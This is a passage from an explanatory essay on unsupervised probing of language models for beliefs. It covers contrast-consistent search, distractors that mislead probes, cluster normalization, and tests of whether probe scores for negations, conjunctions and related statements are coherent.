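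They trained 50 CCS probes from different starting points. They also tried the principal-component method, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. Neither has a consistency loss. All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The principal-component method and k-means now mostly separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

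The effect depended on the data and the model. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, the principal-component method and k-means still found the right answers, while CCS sometimes found the random word instead. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted these activations, the right answer lay along the direction of greatest variation and the random word along the second. The random words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions.

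It may seem odd that a CCS probe could detect the random word at all. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same score and violate the consistency requirement badly. The researcher Samuel Marks raised this problem in the comments on *Discussion: Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a post about the paper. Rohin Shah, one of its authors, replied that the probe detects a combination of the random word and the proposed answer:

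| Proposed answer | Random word | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | −1 |
| positive | Shed | −1 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

The two texts about each review now lie on opposite sides, as the consistency loss requires. Centering, which subtracts the average activation for each proposed answer, does not remove the combination, because the "positive" and "negative" texts each have as many 1s as −1s and so already average zero. When the probe turns its two probabilities into an answer, it labels every "Banana" review positive and every "Shed" review negative.

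Such a combination is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things holds. Truth has the same structure in these experiments, because a text is true when the proposed answer matches the review. Shah pointed out that this makes the problem hard to fix with more centering, since a step that removed every combination involving the proposed answer would also remove truth.

Marks doubted that a model would have a direction for something as useless as the combination of "Banana" and "positive". He ran experiments to refute Shah and reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right. One possible explanation is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers can use them. The combinations may also be a by-product: if a model systematically represents "positive" slightly differently when "Banana" is present,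 a probe can pick up the difference. The strength of the effect seems to vary. A researcher who commented on Marks's post had tested another model and got at most 75% accuracy on a combination, compared with over 90% on each of its parts. Even 75% isn't clear evidence, since ordinary "or" agrees with "exclusive or" in three cases out of four.

### Alice's opinions

Text in real datasets doesn't end in random words, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, they added a randomly chosen sentence stating either that Alice thought it was positive or that she thought it was negative. The prompt ended with a question about what "you" think. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single statement of her opinion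 was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL.

The probe appears to have found Alice's belief rather than the model's, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have found only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match. In that case, Alice's opinion would be just a feature of the text, like "Banana", and the probe's result would not depend on the model representing Alice as a believer.

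A third experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion about the test passage. The task was to choose the topic of a short passage. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she deliberately chose the wrong answer. Half of the test passages were about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on those and mostly correct answers on the rest, so they weren't simply failing at the task. The principal-component method and k-means, which unlike CCS have no consistency loss, stayed accurate on the company passages.

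This last result has not held up well on other models. T5-FLAN-XXL showed no such effect, and Laurito and colleagues, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on any of the three models they tried. They did reproduce the results with random words and, less strongly, those with Alice's stated opinion. On Mistral-7B, adding her opinion lowered the average accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few of the probes predicted her opinion. Her stated opinion is also not, strictly speaking, a belief about the topic, since she knows that the passage is about a company and gives the other answer on principle.

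### Searching without the consistency loss

Leaving out the consistency loss is a more direct way to measure its contribution. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) used the results that Burns and colleagues published with CCS to calculate that the principal-component method reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and the method that looks for two tight clusters reached 98%. These percentages overstate the two methods' performance a little, because guessing would already be 50% accurate. The methods achieved about 91% and 93% of CCS's improvement over guessing.

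Emmons suspects that even the remaining gap may not come from the consistency loss. A CCS probe has an adjustable constant b, which moves the boundary between "yes" and "no", while the other methods fix that boundary at zero. Comparing how well each method ranks answers, without using a boundary, would show whether this difference matters.

Farquhar and colleagues also counted how often CCS and the principal-component method gave the same answer. Two classifiers with independent errors that were each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. In every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than independence would predict. Some extra agreement was to be expected, because any two reasonably accurate methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions. It could also mean that both methods find much the same direction.

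When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on each part of the CCS loss separately, the confidence loss alone did nearly as well as the full method, while the consistency loss alone averaged only 60% to 70% accuracy. Its accuracy also varied much more across 30 starting points, with a standard deviation between 6 and 14 percentage points, compared with close to zero for the full method. This fits the first theorem. If many directions satisfy the consistency loss about equally well, the starting point determines which of them training reaches.

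The confidence loss favors directions with a lot of variation, which helps only if truth is one of them. Schouten and Bloem ran this test on datasets where CCS was already reliable. On COPA, the dataset of causes and effects where the strongest contrast was between pleasant and unpleasant outcomes, the first principal component was 54% accurate and the second was 71% accurate. On RTE, a dataset of inferences, the accuracies were 49% and 68%. In both cases the model represented something close to the right answer, but not as the most salient difference, and a researcher without labels would have no reason to choose the second component.

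The consistency loss sometimes affects what the probe finds. On the three datasets where the principal-component method failed at the final period, CCS typically scored between 92% and 98% at that position. Requiring paired texts to get opposite values helps here because it excludes a direction that is salient for some other reason. It can't exclude a salient direction that also gives the paired texts opposite values, as with sentiment on COPA or "Banana" and "Shed".

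### Is negation already in the pairs?

Someone who thinks that CCS presupposes rationality could reply that even without a consistency loss, the principal-component method assumes that the answers are opposites, because negation is built into the pairs. Emmons's post includes a supporting argument, which he credits to Nora Belrose. The variance that the method maximizes depends on both the size and the opposition of the paired activations, which play the same roles as the confidence and consistency losses. On this view, Emmons compared two versions of the consistency requirement, so their similar accuracy is little evidence of what would happen without it.

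The reply is correct that the researcher's pairs produce the opposition between answers. But the experiment with random words also used contrast pairs, whose texts contradicted each other about the review, and the methods still found the random word. So the pairs explain why the answers are opposed, but not why they are about sentiment or truth.

The technique also doesn't need its pairs to be contradictory. Emmons compares it with a 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which looked for a direction representing gender in word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for much more of the variation in the differences than any other. The words in these pairs don't contradict each other, but subtraction still works because it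 cancels whatever they have in common. Emmons worries that the examples may have been favorable ones, but the logic of the procedure doesn't depend on that. A contrast pair works in the same way, like a controlled experiment in which only one thing changes.

Probes can find truth without contrast pairs, though pairs help somewhat. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared probes with and without pairs on their Quirky Models benchmark. They trained probes on easy questions with the truthful "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with the error-prone "Bob". A probe that had learned to reproduce Bob's errors would score 0%, and one that ranked answers as well as a probe trained and tested on correct answers would score 100%. A standard linear probe trained with labels scored 68% without contrast pairs and 75% with them. A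 labeled probe based on the difference between the average true and average false activations scored 69% without pairs and 72% with them.

So the pairs help a little even when labels are available, but the probes found most of the same information without them. Unsupervised probes need the pairs more because they have no labels showing which differences matter. To write the pairs, the researcher has to know English but doesn't have to assume anything about the model's beliefs.

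### What the prompt asks for

If salience determines what these methods find, they should sometimes find the more salient feature even when the prompt explicitly asks about another. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with datasets including LIAR, which contains political statements labeled both for accuracy and for whether they lean left or right. The two labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method predicted leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still predicted leaning better.

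Results were similar for comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. No method handled both datasets, because the exception on the political statements was a different method, which combined the answers of many principal components and reversed those that disagreed with the majority.

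Canavan and colleagues also tried distractions of different strengths on math problems, where the model had to say which of two solutions was better. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favored one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion may have had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model, but Canavan and colleagues inferred the order of salience from these results, so the same results can't confirm that explanation. Schouten and Bloem's comparison with the principal components is better evidence on this point, because it measures variation separately from accuracy.

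The methods in these tests included ordinary prompting and a probe trained with labels on easy comparisons between numbers. Neither has a consistency loss, so removing the consistency requirement would not solve the problem. Keeping it would not solve the problem either. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same research, Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping on a mixture of math and political questions marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. This labeling would satisfy a rule that liberal and conservative answers to the same question must get opposite labels.

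### Removing a distraction

A researcher can sometimes change what a probe finds by changing what is salient. Laurito and colleagues propose doing this before training, with a method they call cluster normalization:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. This should cancel anything on which the two texts differ, including which one is true, and keep what they share, such as ending in "Banana".
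2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar ones.
3. Center the activations separately within each cluster, again treating the two proposed answers separately.

In the table of positions above, every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has a position of 1. Their average is therefore 1 rather than 0, and subtracting it removes the combination that misled the probe. The information about truth remains as long as each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

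Cluster normalization raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% when random words were added to the prompts, and that of the principal-component method from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels got 94%. When the prompts included Alice's stated opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but the principal-component method improved only from 68% to 69%.

Laurito and colleagues did not change the loss or its consistency requirement, so these gains came entirely from making another feature less salient. The technique works only if the distraction divides the pairs into recognizable clusters and the average of a pair contains no information about which answer is right. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the math problems with a professor's opinion, it made no appreciable difference.

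### Whose beliefs?

The worst distractions so far have been features that nobody would call a belief. A stricter consistency requirement could exclude many of them, for example by making the probe treat conjunctions correctly as well as negations. Only four of the eight ways to mark A, B and "A and B" as true or false are logically possible, so a probe that followed randomly assigned words would pass this test half the time. It would pass on all of twenty separate sets of three statements about one time in a million. Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods will avoid distractions as trivial as "Banana" and "Shed".

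They don't expect the same for the beliefs of other people. A language model would predict internet text better if it represented what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe. If the model represents a character who is mistaken but thinks clearly, that character accepts "A and B" only when she accepts both A and B. Her beliefs will satisfy any rule that all rational believers satisfy, so no such rule can distinguish them from any beliefs the model itself holds. Adding more of the relations among beliefs that holists emphasize would help a search distinguish a believer from something without beliefs, but not one coherent believer from another.

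Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a very capable model would have mostly coherent credences, because even approximating them takes an enormous amount of computation. Richer requirements, strictly applied, could therefore exclude the model's own slightly incoherent beliefs and accept those of a simpler character.

Burns suggested that few features would behave like knowledge, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that models can represent a very large number of features and that the candidates may be hard to tell apart. People who wonder whether they are wrong about something often imagine what would follow if they were. A capable model might do the same and represent a version of itself that differs on exactly one question. If that were the question the researcher cared about, the two sets of beliefs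 would agree on everything the researcher could check.

This argument is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. Farquhar and colleagues looked for cases in which CCS clearly found someone else's beliefs, using statements that implied a political position associated with mistaken beliefs. They found mostly inaccurate and inconsistent probes. Most of the researchers still had 90% to 95% confidence in the hypothesis because they considered the results messy, though one put it at 75%. The argument also assumes that the model has its own beliefs, which a probe could confuse with a character's. A commenter on their post objected that a model trained only to predict human text has no beliefs of its own, and that the nearest equivalent would be something like an average of human opinion.

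Prompts that ask for a more careful speaker can improve unsupervised probes, but they may only make information about which claims are true more salient. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did better on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt described a Professor Smith who answers literally and avoids popular myths. The same instructions worked without the professor. On another set of tricky claims, Laurito and colleagues found that the professor prompt improved CCS from 66% to 76% and the principal-component method from 66% to 79%. They think the prompt leads the model to simulate a different quality of knowledge. But a probe trained with labels scored 81% whichever prompt they used, so the information about which claims were true was apparently just as available without the professor.

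Mallen and colleagues ran a more controlled test, because they knew which answers each character would give. Encouragingly, probes in the middle layers usually still detected the correct answer when the prompt mentioned Bob, even though the model itself answered wrongly. When they trained CCS and the principal-component method on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard ones with Bob, both scored 54% on the scale described above. But when they trained on all the questions, with both characters mixed together, CCS fell to 15% and the principal-component method to 36%.

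The mixed training set also contained harder questions, so Bob's presence may not explain the whole drop. But the consistency loss gave CCS no advantage in separating Bob's answers from the truth. Training only on prompts with Alice worked better, but a researcher has to know that Alice is the one who answers correctly to choose those prompts.

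## Can coherence be tested instead of assumed?

Suppose the police officer who picked out five matching witnesses then asks them whether it was raining. Their agreement about the traffic light proves nothing, because the officer chose them for it. But that choice didn't guarantee that they would agree about the rain, and five people guessing yes or no would all give the same answer only one time in sixteen. If they do agree, that is some evidence that they weren't just guessing.

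Contrast-consistent search (CCS) adjusts a direction until a statement and its negation get scores that sum to one. A test of coherence therefore needs cases that were not used in training, and the more they differ from the training data, the less the training can explain a good result. The weakest test uses new pairs of statements, and CCS can fail even that. Roger found that its probes often score both answers to an unfamiliar question as true, or both as false. A stronger test uses new subjects, such as medicines for a probe trained on cities. The strongest uses relations that played no part in training, such as conjunction ("and"), disjunction ("or"), entailment and paraphrase.

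### Designing the test

A test that avoids the circle could go like this:

1. Find a direction without using the relation in question. For example, use labels on simple statements, or use negation pairs if the test will be about "and" and "or".
2. Fix the probe, then score every statement separately. Averaging the two scores in a pair, as CCS does, would make them sum to one automatically.
3. Choose groups of logically related statements about subjects that were not in the training data.
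4. Measure how far each group's scores are from the nearest scores that obey the probability axioms. If a statement gets 0.9 and its negation 0.3, the nearest coherent scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so each has to move by 0.1.
5. Repeat the measurement with random directions and with directions for features other than truth.

The comparisons in the last step are essential because scores can be coherent for trivial reasons. A direction along which activations barely vary gives every statement a score of about 0.5. Such scores satisfy negation consistency and can also satisfy the constraints on conjunction and disjunction. A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" can all have a probability of 0.5, as they do when A and B both say that the same fair coin landed heads. A fair comparison therefore needs directions that spread the scores equally widely.

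Some relations are also easy to satisfy by chance. "Not both A and B" holds in three of the four combinations of truth values, so random answers satisfy it 75% of the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes ModelLog, a system that accounts for this. It calculates a logical formula's probability from a language model's output probabilities, then compares the result with what uniform probabilities would give.

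The result of a coherence test also depends on which statements it includes. A probe that only detected the word "not" would mark every sentence without it as true and every sentence with it as false. It would pass a test on A, B, "not A", "A and B" and "A or B", because A and B could both be true. It would fail a test that included "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", which can't both be true, or one that included A and "A or not B", because it would mark A as true and "A or not B" as false.

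In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) worry that a probe might track a less obvious alternative to truth, the feature "true and commonly believed". They point out that the probability of this feature and that of its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", always sum to one. But the probe would score the negated sentence on whether it is itself true and commonly believed, not on whether the original sentence has the opposite feature. If a true statement is little known, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. The probe would give both a low score and fail the test, so the test set should include obscure truths. A probe that tracked the beliefs of a clear-thinking character whom the model is simulating would pass whatever statements the researcher chose.

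Accuracy is the hardest thing to control for. True statements are consistent with each other, so a probe that classifies every statement correctly will be coherent even if the model stores each fact separately. Coherence is more informative where the probe is wrong. If a model represents bats as birds and its beliefs form a web, it should also represent "Bats are not birds" as false and "Bats are birds or fish" as true.

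Suppose a probe is right about 90% of statements and 90% of their negations. If its errors were independent, it would label one member of a pair true and the other false in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If it were always right on 80% of the pairs and at chance on the rest, it would be consistent on all of the 80% and half of the remaining 20%, or 90% of pairs. A figure above 90% would mean that its mistakes on a statement and its negation match more often than in either case, as a believer's mistakes would.

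A good result on a coherence test is evidence of coherence only among the statements tested together. Testing a statement and its negation can provide evidence that the pair is coherent, and testing a few linked statements, such as A, B and "A and B", can do the same for a small cluster. To provide evidence of a coherent web of beliefs, a test would have to check together many statements that cover different subjects but bear on one another.

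### Probes trained without "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment with negations comes close to this design. They used Meta's language model LLaMA 30B and probes designed by other researchers, which were small neural networks trained on labeled sentences. The training sentences covered subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and contained few negations. They tested the probes first on scientific facts, a subject absent from the training data, and then on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second round, they added the affirmative facts and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data.

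| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

On the negated facts, these probes did better than a probe that ignored "not" completely would, but worse than one that treated it correctly. The first would get about 18% right, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right about the original fact, and the second would stay above 80%.

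The accuracies in the table also put a lower limit on how often the probe was incoherent. A probe that is right about a statement and wrong about its negation has labeled both true or both false. The share of such pairs can't be smaller than the difference between the probe's accuracy on statements and its accuracy on their negations. At the fourth layer from the end, that difference is about 45 points, so the probe labeled at least about 45% of pairs inconsistently, assuming it was equally accurate on the statements whose negations were tested.

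Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the three layers, but their accuracy across settings was only 50% to 57%. The last-layer probe had learned to detect "not", giving affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones an average of 0.04.

Centering the activations should have prevented this, and largely would have for a linear probe. After centering, the affirmative and negated sentences have the same average position along any direction, so a linear probe can hardly separate the two groups almost completely. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units and could draw curved boundaries. At the eighth layer from the end, the probe separated the two groups much less well, yet it still had a low loss and was right 50% of the time. It had found some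 other feature that satisfied the constraint.

### Is the probe inconsistent, or the model?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute failures like these to the model. They trained four kinds of probes, including linear ones, on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The table shows how many topics the probes succeeded on in each model. "Instruct" and "Chat" versions were further trained to follow instructions.

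| Model | Topics |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its Chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B and its Chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and the choice of probe made little difference from the 13B Chat version onward. The researchers conclude that the directions for affirmative and negated statements agree better in more capable models.

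Their standard for success was weak, however. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. They also trained probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, which cannot represent truth. Three of the four probes scored 0.50 to 0.52, but the fourth scored 0.58, which would have counted as a success. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0 on the same topic, so the probes depend on something the model learned. But a reported success on negations could mean anything from a perfect score to a score that a random network can match.

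A high AUROC would not establish coherence either. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to true affirmative statements, 0.1 to false ones, 0.3 to true negations and 0.2 to false negations. Within each kind of sentence, it scores the true ones above the false ones, so its AUROC is 1 for both kinds. But it gives "Paris is in Germany" 0.1 and "Paris is not in Germany" 0.3, which sum to 0.4 when they should sum to 1. So the results show only that a single direction carries some information about the truth of both a statement and its negation.

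There is also evidence that the probes are partly at fault. Schouten and Bloem found a truth direction for sentences about cities that worked whether or not a sentence contained "not". They used Llama 2 7B, the same model on which Bao and colleagues' probes failed for every topic, including cities. The two studies used slightly different layers, but a more important difference is that Schouten and Bloem's sentences included negations.

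Their second direction ignored any "not". It works as well as the truth direction on affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those doesn't determine which of the two it learns. The probe can therefore fail on negations even if the model has a direction that handles them correctly. The trend in Bao and colleagues' results might then mean that truth is more salient in capable models, so probes are more likely to find it by default.

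### Testing harmful statements and their opposites

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* uses CCS to test a relation that the CCS loss leaves out. Each harmful statement, such as a stereotype about a group of people, is paired with a harmless counterpart. The researchers add "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, which makes four texts per pair, and train a CCS probe on them. The loss compares the "Yes" and "No" copies of each statement but never compares the harmful statement with the harmless one, so it does not directly require the probe to treat those two statements as opposites.

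One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If the harmless statement gets 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", and the harmful one gets 0.2 and 0.8, the index is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the probe scores both "Yes" texts at 0.85 and both "No" texts at 0.15, the index is about 0.75. But if all four scores are 0.5, the index is 0.5, even though they are coherent. The index therefore penalizes inconsistency and, like the confidence loss in CCS, also penalizes scores near 0.5.

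The study covered 16 models. As a control, the researchers took pairs that differed only by the word "not" and replaced that word with a meaningless string, "ttt". Scores got worse only in the models that had separated harmful and harmless statements well. In those models, then, the opposition depended on the word "not" itself rather than just on the presence of an extra word.

This supports consistency between pairs of opposed statements, but the consistency may not be about truth, since a direction for social acceptability would also put a stereotype and its denial on opposite sides. Some of the pairs were also not negations. For example, "Women are too emotional to lead" was paired with the harmless statement "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Someone could coherently reject both, so scores that sum to less than one would not always be a mistake.

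### "And", "or" and longer chains

For Llama 3.1 8B only, Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. All four kinds of probes scored above 0.5 on every topic for both relations. Conjunctions were easier than disjunctions for three topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. No conjunctions or disjunctions appeared in the training data, so the loss or the labels alone can't explain the probes' success on them.

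Measuring AUROC on conjunctions and disjunctions is still a less demanding test than it seems. A direction that records only how many of the two parts are true would get an AUROC of 1 on both. True conjunctions have two true parts and false ones have at most one, while true disjunctions have at least one true part and false ones have none. Yet this direction would give "A and B" exactly the same score as "A or B".

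Even a direction that represented only whether the second part was true would rank every true conjunction above two of the three kinds of false ones and tie it with the third. Its AUROC would be about 0.83 if the three kinds were equally common. To test whether a model distinguishes "and" from "or", a researcher would have to take one true and one false statement and check that the probe scores their disjunction as true and their conjunction as false. Bao and colleagues' results are compatible with a small cluster of coherent scores, but also with a model that represents only the truth of the parts.

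*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) uses larger groups of statements, in which the truth of some depends on the truth of others. In a grounded group, the chain of dependence ends in something settled, while in a circular group it leads back to where it started. The paper pairs each circular group with a grounded counterpart that has the same correct answer, then measures how far the model's activation at the end of the question lies along a truth direction.

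In grounded groups, position along this direction separated questions with the answer "true" from those with the answer "false", with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85. In circular groups, the signal toward the right answer was 0.31 standard deviations weaker. A truth direction can therefore carry the result of working through several linked statements. This is evidence at the level of a small cluster, but it concerns only one answer per group and does not show whether the scores for all the statements would be consistent with one another.

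### How scores respond to context

For a holist, beliefs must influence one another as well as agree. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied whether a probe's score for a statement changes when related statements come before it. One example concerns when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there. The last sentence gives the answer as either "June", which contradicts the premises, or "December", which follows from them.

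The researchers trained some probes without premises, so entailment played no part in finding their directions. One of these, a linear probe trained with labels on Llama 2 7B, gave answers an average score of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after premises that entailed the answer, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. Its direction was therefore sensitive to what followed from the premises.

But the probe's scores also changed in response to irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters, and defined the error as the resulting change in score divided by the change the real premises caused. If a real premise raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 and random characters raise it to 0.7, the error is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. A probe that ignored irrelevant text would have an error of zero, but this one averaged 0.90 for unrelated premises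 and 1.04 for random characters, so irrelevant text changed its scores about as much as relevant text did.

The errors include both increases and decreases, so the irrelevant movements may have been random and partly canceled out, whereas the relevant ones mostly went in the right direction. Training on examples with premises reduced the errors to between 0.5 and 0.6, but it also exposed the probes to how an answer relates to its premises, which makes them less suitable for a test.

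Another experiment reversed the premises by calling them incorrect. A model could coherently accept what the text says, in which case the score for an answer the premise supports should fall. It could also rely on its own assessment of whether the premise was true, in which case the label should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues measured departures from each of these policies, which a model can't fully follow at once, and compared OLMo, an open language model, with a version trained to follow instructions. In later layers, the instruction-trained version was more inclined to accept what the text said.

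Their most direct evidence that one state depends on another comes from changing the activations. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the representation of a premise toward "false" along the truth direction without changing the text. Scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for answers that the premise supported and rose for answers that it contradicted. In the earlier example of a model with an isolated state for each sentence, moving one state would not affect the others.

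This experiment supports dependence within a small cluster, an answer and the premises that precede it. All of the statements were in the same prompt, so the experiment tests how the model uses text it has just read. It doesn't show whether beliefs acquired in training, such as those about trees and cats in oaks, depend on one another in the same way. To test whether the model's beliefs form a web, a researcher would have to change one stored belief and see whether related beliefs changed across many subjects.

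### Hundreds of statements, two at a time

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports the broadest measurement so far. It covers 12 language models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, about which a model should have no belief. The main probe, introduced in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), divides probability among "true", "false" and "neither".

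To relate two statements x and P, they also probed sentences of the form "Given x, P". In the three-valued logic they adopted, such a sentence has the same value as P (true, false or neither) unless x is false, in which case it is neither. The probability that "Given x, P" is true therefore can't exceed the probability that P is true. Three similar inequalities complete the test of coherence for a pair.

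In every model and subject area, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent, meaning that they satisfied all four inequalities. This standard is strict, since a probe that gave P 0.90 and "Given x, P" 0.91 would fail. Dies and colleagues therefore also measured the distance to the nearest coherent scores, as the root-mean-square adjustment across the nine probabilities involved. The typical distance was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. By comparison, a probe that gave x and P a probability of 1 and "Given x, P" a probability of 0 would be at a distance of about 0.32.

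These distances are small, but they are weak evidence that the models themselves are coherent. A probe that always gave one third to each category would satisfy all four inequalities exactly. The probes in this study were more informative than that, but the researchers trained them on labels. The labels for "Given x, P" came from the truth table for this logic, so the relation was part of the training. Accurate probes for both kinds of sentence would be close to coherent because the labels are coherent. The distance was smallest for cities, where the facts are most clear-cut, as expected if accuracy explained the result. A simpler probe gave larger distances, so the result also depended on the choice of probe.

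Dies and colleagues got different estimates when they probed "x and P" and "P and x", which does look like a failure of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein give this kind of reordering as an example of a change that should not affect a measured belief.

The study's main measure, stability, compares each belief with hundreds of other statements. The stability of a belief P is the share of the model's other beliefs and open questions x for which "Given x, P" still scores above the threshold for belief. Among beliefs with similar scores, the less stable ones tended to shift more when a user repeatedly challenged them. This pattern appeared in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but it was statistically clear in only 11 of them. One combination clearly showed the opposite pattern.

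Most of these comparisons are between largely unrelated statements, such as the locations of two cities. A rational person's confidence that Surat is in India shouldn't change when someone mentions that Oslo is in Norway. If a model's confidence falls, its belief is sensitive to irrelevant context, as in the experiments with unrelated premises. This is useful to know, but it differs from the dependence Davidson described between a belief about a tree and beliefs about leaves and soil.

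Testing pairs of statements also can't establish that all the statements are coherent together. Suppose someone gives Anna, Ben and Carla each a 50% chance of winning a race and is certain that no two of them will both win. These beliefs are coherent for any two runners, whose chances add up to 100%, but not for all three, whose chances add up to 150%. Hundreds of thousands of pairs could each be coherent even if the full set of statements contained contradictions like this one. Dies and colleagues' study includes enough statements to form a web of belief, but its test supports conclusions only about the coherence of pairs.

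### Coherent answers

Coherence is much easier to test in what a model writes. *LogiConBench*, a benchmark of logical consistency, contains 280,000 groups of two to five statements that a program generated from logical formulas. In one task, a model is given a group with a proposed truth value for each statement and has to decide whether those values contradict each other. In a harder task, it has to list every consistent set of truth values.

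The researchers tested 14 models, and the best were right 85% to 95% of the time on the first task. GPT-5 did best on the second, but even with three worked examples in the prompt, it gave a complete and correct list for an average of only 34% of groups. Its score was 51% for groups of three and 16% for groups of five. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what models can do now.

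More importantly, such a task measures whether a model can work out which combinations of truth values are possible. The sentences combine randomly chosen nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the model doesn't have to believe any of them. A logic teacher could score 100% and still have contradictory opinions about her brother, and a child with sensible, consistent beliefs might be unable to do the exercise. Performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced the random sentences with common-sense or false statements, because the models translated the sentences into symbols first.

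That translation is also a reason not to infer a coherent internal state from coherent answers. A model that writes out its reasoning can find and remove a contradiction before it answers, much as REFLEX, described earlier, used a separate solver to repair a model's answers. The procedure as a whole is then consistent, but the activations for the individual statements may still conflict.

A model can also give the right answers by applying a rule about sentences. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The models mostly recognized the absurdity. They also recognized that it disappears if the speaker is reading the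 first part aloud from a worksheet. When the models reasoned before answering, the worksheet setting made them 53 percentage points more likely to answer that the sentence made sense.

Zheng and colleagues then compared two sets of judgments by the same model. They described what a speaker believed and what evidence she had, and asked what she could say. Separately, they asked what someone who had said a given sentence might believe. If the second judgments came from reasoning about speakers, they should have matched the first. The second judgments were sound, but they often didn't match, and letting the models reason made mismatches more common. In their written reasoning, the models tended to recall the paradox and apply a known rule, and some mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases.

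A probe's scores do not reliably predict what a model will do with a claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared probe scores with behavior for 1,800 combinations of a statement and a character that a model had learned to play. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.16 on one measure of behavior. So coherence in answers and coherence in probe scores need separate tests.

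An interpretivist such as Dennett might not mind if the internal states were messy, since on his view a system's behavior makes it a believer. But he would want to see the model rely on its supposed beliefs in many situations, and sorting random sentences into consistent lists gives the model no opportunity to do that.

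## Is it a fault to build rationality into a measure of belief?

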